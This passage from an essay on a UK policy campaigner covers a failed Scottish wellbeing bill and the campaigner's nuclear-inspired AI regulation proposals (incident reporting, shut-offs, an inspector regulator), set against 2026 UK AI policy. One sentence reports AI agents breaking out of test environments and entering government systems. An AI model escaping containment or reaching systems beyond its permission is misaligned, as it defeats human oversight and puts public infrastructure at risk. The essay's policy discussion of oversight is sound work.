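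The manifesto promised a law requiring all public bodies to consider the long-term consequences of their decisions. Brian and Hilton date the manifesto to April 2020, before the resolution that supposedly led to it. The year must be 2021, because *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill webinar* (Guy, 2025) places the parties' commitments around the election of May 2021. The pledge, as Brian and Hilton quote it, does not mention a commissioner. The plan for a commissioner came later, when the Green politician Patrick Harvie joined the government with responsibility for appointing one.

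*Wellbeing & sustainable development*, by Scotland's International Development Alliance, also claims credit for the 2021 commitment on behalf of the Alliance and other organisations, and says the Alliance had been calling for such a law since 2020. Brian and Hilton knew that charities were campaigning on sustainable development, but thought none of them had raised the representation of future generations. But the SNP used the charities' preferred title for the bill, and Guy reports that most parties' manifestos contained a similar commitment. A resolution at the SNP conference is unlikely to explain what the other parties promised. This makes the secretariat's original 95% for attribution look too high and casts doubt on its 95% for counterfactual impact.

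In September 2021 the Scottish Government said it would bring forward a bill, but by September 2023 it said only that it would "continue to explore" one. That December it held a consultation, which included the idea of a commissioner, and then decided not to legislate. Ministers preferred to reform the existing National Performance Framework, which sets out Scotland's national goals.

Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, kept the idea alive by introducing her own bill in March 2025. Larks and Myers would have recognised some of the objections to it. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025), 28 of the 41 people and organisations who answered the question wanted a commissioner. But some found the proposed duty too vague, others found it too weak, and another committee worried about how broadly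 the bill defined wellbeing. The government called the bill "unnecessary" and a burden on public bodies. The timing was also bad, because the Parliament had agreed in September 2025 not to create any more commissioners whose main job was advocacy.

On 22 January 2026 the Scottish Parliament rejected the bill by 91 votes to 25 (Scottish Parliament, 2026). In *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill*, Pickering reported Boyack's complaint that the SNP had promised the bill in its manifesto and then voted it down weeks before an election.

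A month before the vote, Hilton, writing as weeatquince, thought the bill unlikely to pass. Hilton had lowered its impact score from medium to low and cut the attribution to 45%, but still saw some value in the government's alternative, a proposed new purpose for the National Performance Framework of improving wellbeing "now and in the future". This would capture much of what the campaign wanted, though as a nudge and not a legal duty.

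### Doors that will open

In October 2021, when the Scottish promise still looked sound, Hilton's main advice to other campaigners was to make sure they were "pushing on doors that will open if pushed". Hilton thought that charities often ask for things impossible in the current political climate when a smaller step in the same direction might be possible, and that there was no point in pushing for something that would happen anyway.

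It is hard to follow both parts of this advice at once, because the easiest changes to win are often those that would have happened anyway. The review of risk assessment may have been one of these. In Scotland, the difficulty was instead turning an easily won promise into law. For the UK, Brian and Hilton suggested spending less effort on the full bill and looking for smaller steps towards it.

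## AI policies borrowed from nuclear safety

The future generations bill applied to every field of government, but Hilton had also drafted policies specifically for artificial intelligence by asking how the UK keeps its nuclear power stations safe. Hilton wrote them as private notes in 2019 and posted them on the Effective Altruism Forum under the username weeatquince on 16 December 2022, for an event that encouraged people to share unfinished work. Hilton left the original text unchanged and added comments in brackets.

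The notes are best read as a historical document. Hilton wrote them to test personal fit for policy work, drafted the section on regulation largely from memory, and thought the result fell short of proper policy research. The footnotes suggest that Hilton began in 2018 and was still adding material in mid-2019. At that time, governments were doing very little about transformative AI, AI that could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power. Hilton mainly worried that people might misuse such a system or be unable to control it.

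Hilton took each thing the UK does well in civil nuclear safety and looked for a policy that would do the same for AI. Almost all the policies in the notes are ones that a single country could adopt without a treaty.

### Seven principles

Hilton drew seven principles from nuclear practice: recognition, responsibility, research, record, regulate, resilience and safeguarding.

Recognition means the government accepts that a risk exists, and responsibility means a particular minister has to deal with it, as the business secretary did for radiation leaks from nuclear sites. Hilton wanted something similar for AI, but experts disagreed so much about transformative AI in 2019 that Hilton doubted whether a sensible government would recognise the risk yet. Hilton therefore asked academics to establish how far they agreed, and asked the government to look at least 20 years ahead for catastrophic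 risks of every kind. If this search identified AI as a risk, officials should add it to the National Risk Register and put a minister in charge. By 2022 Hilton no longer thought governments had to name existential risk from AI. They could instead check that rules written for today's harms would not get in the way if AI became far more dangerous.

For research, Hilton proposed a think tank inside government with both policy and technical staff, and public money for outside work on AI safety and ethics. Hilton estimated that 0.1% of the research councils' £3 billion annual budget, or £3 million, would pay for all the technical AI safety research in the world, though the estimate was based on the budgets of just three organisations. In 2022 Hilton was "very cautious and unsure" about the outside funding, because state money for AI could speed up AI capabilities. Hilton still supported paying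 for work on governance and ethics, and perhaps on technical safety, but wanted the government to consider restrictions first.

Record is about learning from accidents. Countries rate nuclear incidents on an international scale, report the serious ones to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and share the details through a web system. Hilton gave the example of a British power station that found signs of a malfunction and soon learned that an American plant had dealt with similar problems. AI had no such system, and Hilton suggested that a single country could start one. In 2022 Hilton downgraded this idea to "nice to have", but it now looks like one of the better ones on the list. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI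 safety. By then AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

Resilience relies on "defence in depth", which means using several independent safeguards so that if one fails, another still works. Hilton gave the example of a bomber that lost a wing over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. Five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. For AI, Hilton suggested that officials study manual shut-offs for the internet or the electricity supply, and invest in general computer security. In 2022 Hilton thought there was little to do on this yet, beyond supporting research into how civilisation could survive and recover from a disaster.

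In the nuclear industry, safeguarding means keeping civil material out of weapons, using vetted staff, high fences and armed police. Hilton's equivalent for AI was security clearances for staff at DeepMind, the AI company based in London, and government help with its cybersecurity. Hilton later thought this was probably excessive for the time being and might worsen a race to build AI.

### A regulator modelled on nuclear inspectors

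Hilton remained enthusiastic about a regulator modelled on the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees safety and security at Britain's civil nuclear sites. The ONR is a public body but operates at arm's length from ministers and reports to Parliament. Hilton said that 97% of its funding came from fees it charged the sites.

The ONR sets goals and lets each operator choose how to meet them. The operator has to show, in a document called a safety case, that it meets the conditions of its licence. Inspectors, who tend to have long experience of the industry, study the safety case, visit the site and read the operator's own reports. When they find a problem, a quick and constructive conversation resolves it about 90% of the time.

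Hilton's AI regulator would work in much the same way. A levy on AI companies would fund it, if that was not too great a burden, and its inspectors would be leading technical experts. They would check random samples of a company's projects and code, and companies would need advance permission only in certain extreme cases. Small-scale experiments might get lighter rules. Inspectors could enter premises, seize evidence, order improvements and take a company to court, but would rarely use these powers. Directors could be legally responsible for failures.

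Hilton wanted the regulator to deal with small harms as well as large ones, as the ONR does by covering ordinary workplace safety. An inspector who sees a company being careless about minor risks has some reason to worry about major ones. Hilton also wanted the regulator to cover the government's use of AI, including by the armed forces.

One of Hilton's examples was a company that wants to put driverless cars on public roads. A conventional rulebook might require the software to recognise people in a standard test. Hilton's regulator would ask the company to show that its cars would not cause casualties, and let it choose the evidence. Since the risks are unclear, the company would need permission before using the cars on public roads. Inspectors would then question the evidence, review a sample of the code and find out which director was responsible for safety. If they discovered that engineers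 were slow to report near misses, they would probably start by talking to the company. They would order improvements or go to court only if that failed.

In 2022 Hilton was still "very very keen" on AI regulation, provided the government did it well. Hilton imagined regulators who would mostly support safety work, prevent misuse and check how companies were run, but could "step in at an emergency crunch point to pull the plug".

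### How far the comparison holds

Applying nuclear safety policies to AI is worth taking seriously because the two industries have similar problems. The worst accidents are rare or have never happened, so regulators can't wait for one to happen and then learn from it. Companies also know much more about their technology than most officials do, so there is good reason to hire expert inspectors and make companies prove that their technology is safe.

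But a regulator that sets goals needs to know what counts as safe. For driverless cars, it can use the number of casualties. A general-purpose AI model has so many uses that it is much harder to say which outcomes matter and how much risk is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed this gap first, finding that the UK had not defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds for AI.

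Even with a definition, a developer might be unable to show that its model met it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Engineers can usually explain in advance how a reactor will behave if its cooling fails. If AI developers can't do the equivalent, a regulator would have to either refuse permission or approve safety cases that it could not properly check.

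Small failures may also be less informative in AI. A power station stays much the same from year to year, whereas AI developers keep replacing their models. A good record is evidence that the company has good habits, but weaker evidence about what the next model will do.

The biggest difference is probably jurisdiction, because British nuclear sites are all in Britain, while American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading AI models. Many Chinese models are also "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run them, and the MPs noted that these are hard to control after release. A regulator could shut down a British data centre but could not recall a file that thousands of people had copied. Hilton hoped that good regulation in the UK would encourage good regulation elsewhere, and briefly suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Without such a body, a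 British regulator could do little about most of the risk.

Some critics, including Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, think it is too early for most rules of this sort. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025, Ball took the prospect of superintelligence soon seriously, but preferred layers of technical defence and private forms of governance to heavy-handed regulation. The nuclear model, which Ball was not criticising, avoids part of the problem of making rules too early because it has few fixed rules. But a government can still set up the wrong institution if it doesn't yet know what the institution will face.

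Hilton had listed that danger in an earlier post, *AI & Policy 1/3*. Hilton also listed the objection that AI institutions might slow down the countries best able to handle transformative AI, so that somewhere worse developed it first. Hilton still thought well-designed institutions were a good bet, because they usually make better decisions, but had only "medium" confidence in this conclusion.

### Where AI ranked among Hilton's priorities

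The same post, *AI & Policy 1/3*, helps explain why someone worried about AI would spend years on risk assessments and planning laws. Hilton placed policies on a scale from general reforms, which help governments make better decisions about everything, to specific measures aimed at transformative AI. Hilton thought specific measures would tend to have more effect, and noted that most campaign groups choose specific goals. But good specific measures were hard to find while nobody knew how AI would develop, and telling politicians how powerful AI could become might start an arms race.

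Hilton therefore recommended building flexible institutions first, but did not rule out specific policies that were clearly good. Hilton also worried that this was motivated reasoning, because it implied that the subjects Hilton knew best were the most important.

In August 2020, writing as weeatquince to introduce the parliamentary group's first impact report, Hilton questioned whether effective altruists had chosen the right policy areas. He argued that even if the best programmers should work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), the best policy people might do more good working on resilience, institution design, macroeconomics or nuclear non-proliferation.

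In a 2022 reply to Bergal during the dispute over funding, Hilton roughly estimated that AI risks were three times as likely as biological and unknown risks, but that UK policy could address the others about six times as easily. Taken at face value, these estimates make policy work on the other risks twice as valuable. Hilton wrote that UK policy had "a very minimal chance" of reducing existential risk from AI because the subject was outside what politicians would consider. Low-risk requests were still easy to find, such as asking the government to be cautious about military AI or giving it reasons to hire staff who understood risk.

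This ranking depended heavily on the politics of the time. If the other risks had been only three times as easy to address, the two kinds of work would have ranked equally. By late 2026 the prime minister was publicly warning about losing control of AI, so the gap has probably narrowed a lot. Hilton's numbers might now favour AI, although one more person may make less difference once a subject is popular.

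Hilton's strong support for a regulator, only months after that comment, is consistent with this view. A good regulator could be very valuable even if the UK seemed unlikely to create one.

In the December 2025 review, Hilton, writing as weeatquince, leaned more towards specific policies than before and thought that "more specific work on specific risks" could have achieved more, but did not say which risks. Hilton also wrote of being glad to have moved on, partly because of how UK policy had developed on topics like AI, but did not explain the connection. As of May 2026, the forum listed no newer posts by weeatquince.

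### British AI policy in late 2026

The UK now has parts of what Hilton proposed, but no AI regulator. The closest thing is the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, which tests the most powerful models before their release. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, compared this to crash-testing a car and reported that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The institute has more than a hundred technical experts, so it resembles both the technical think tank Hilton wanted inside government and a team of inspectors.

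The institute can't compel anyone, however. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI, the most capable kind, and that the institute depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or get a company to act when they disagree about safety. Nuclear inspectors can settle most problems with a conversation partly because the operator knows that they have legal powers, which the institute lacks.

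Besides incident reporting, the ten gaps the MPs listed included the lack of powers to stop a deployment and weak protection for whistleblowers. Hilton had covered both in the notes, but there is no sign that the MPs got these ideas from Hilton, and such powers and protections are fairly standard in safety regulation.

Ministers have accepted part of the argument for expert institutions. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that early laws to protect child factory workers achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate of just four people in 1833. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not commit the government to an AI regulator in that passage. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that month that the government was struggling to agree how far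 its rules should go and which risks they should cover. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

The government has gone further on responsibility and recognition. Narayan has a seat at the cabinet table, and according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Burnham warned on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20 countries to agree that developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. AI was still missing from the public risk register in December 2025, though weeatquince noted that the government discussed it in its Chronic Risk Analysis and National Security Strategy.

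The government has also allocated far more money than the £3 million Hilton requested for safety research. The latest Budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though much of this may go on cybersecurity, so the two sums are not directly comparable. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the main law that the Prime Minister's Office promised in November, also concerns cybersecurity. It would bring data centres under tougher rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which is narrower than a duty on AI developers to report when their systems misbehave.

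Hilton ended the notes by predicting that a serious event, such as a massive cyberattack using machine learning, might lead the public to demand regulation, and that it would be useful to have proposals ready. In November 2026 hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently using AI tools. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences.
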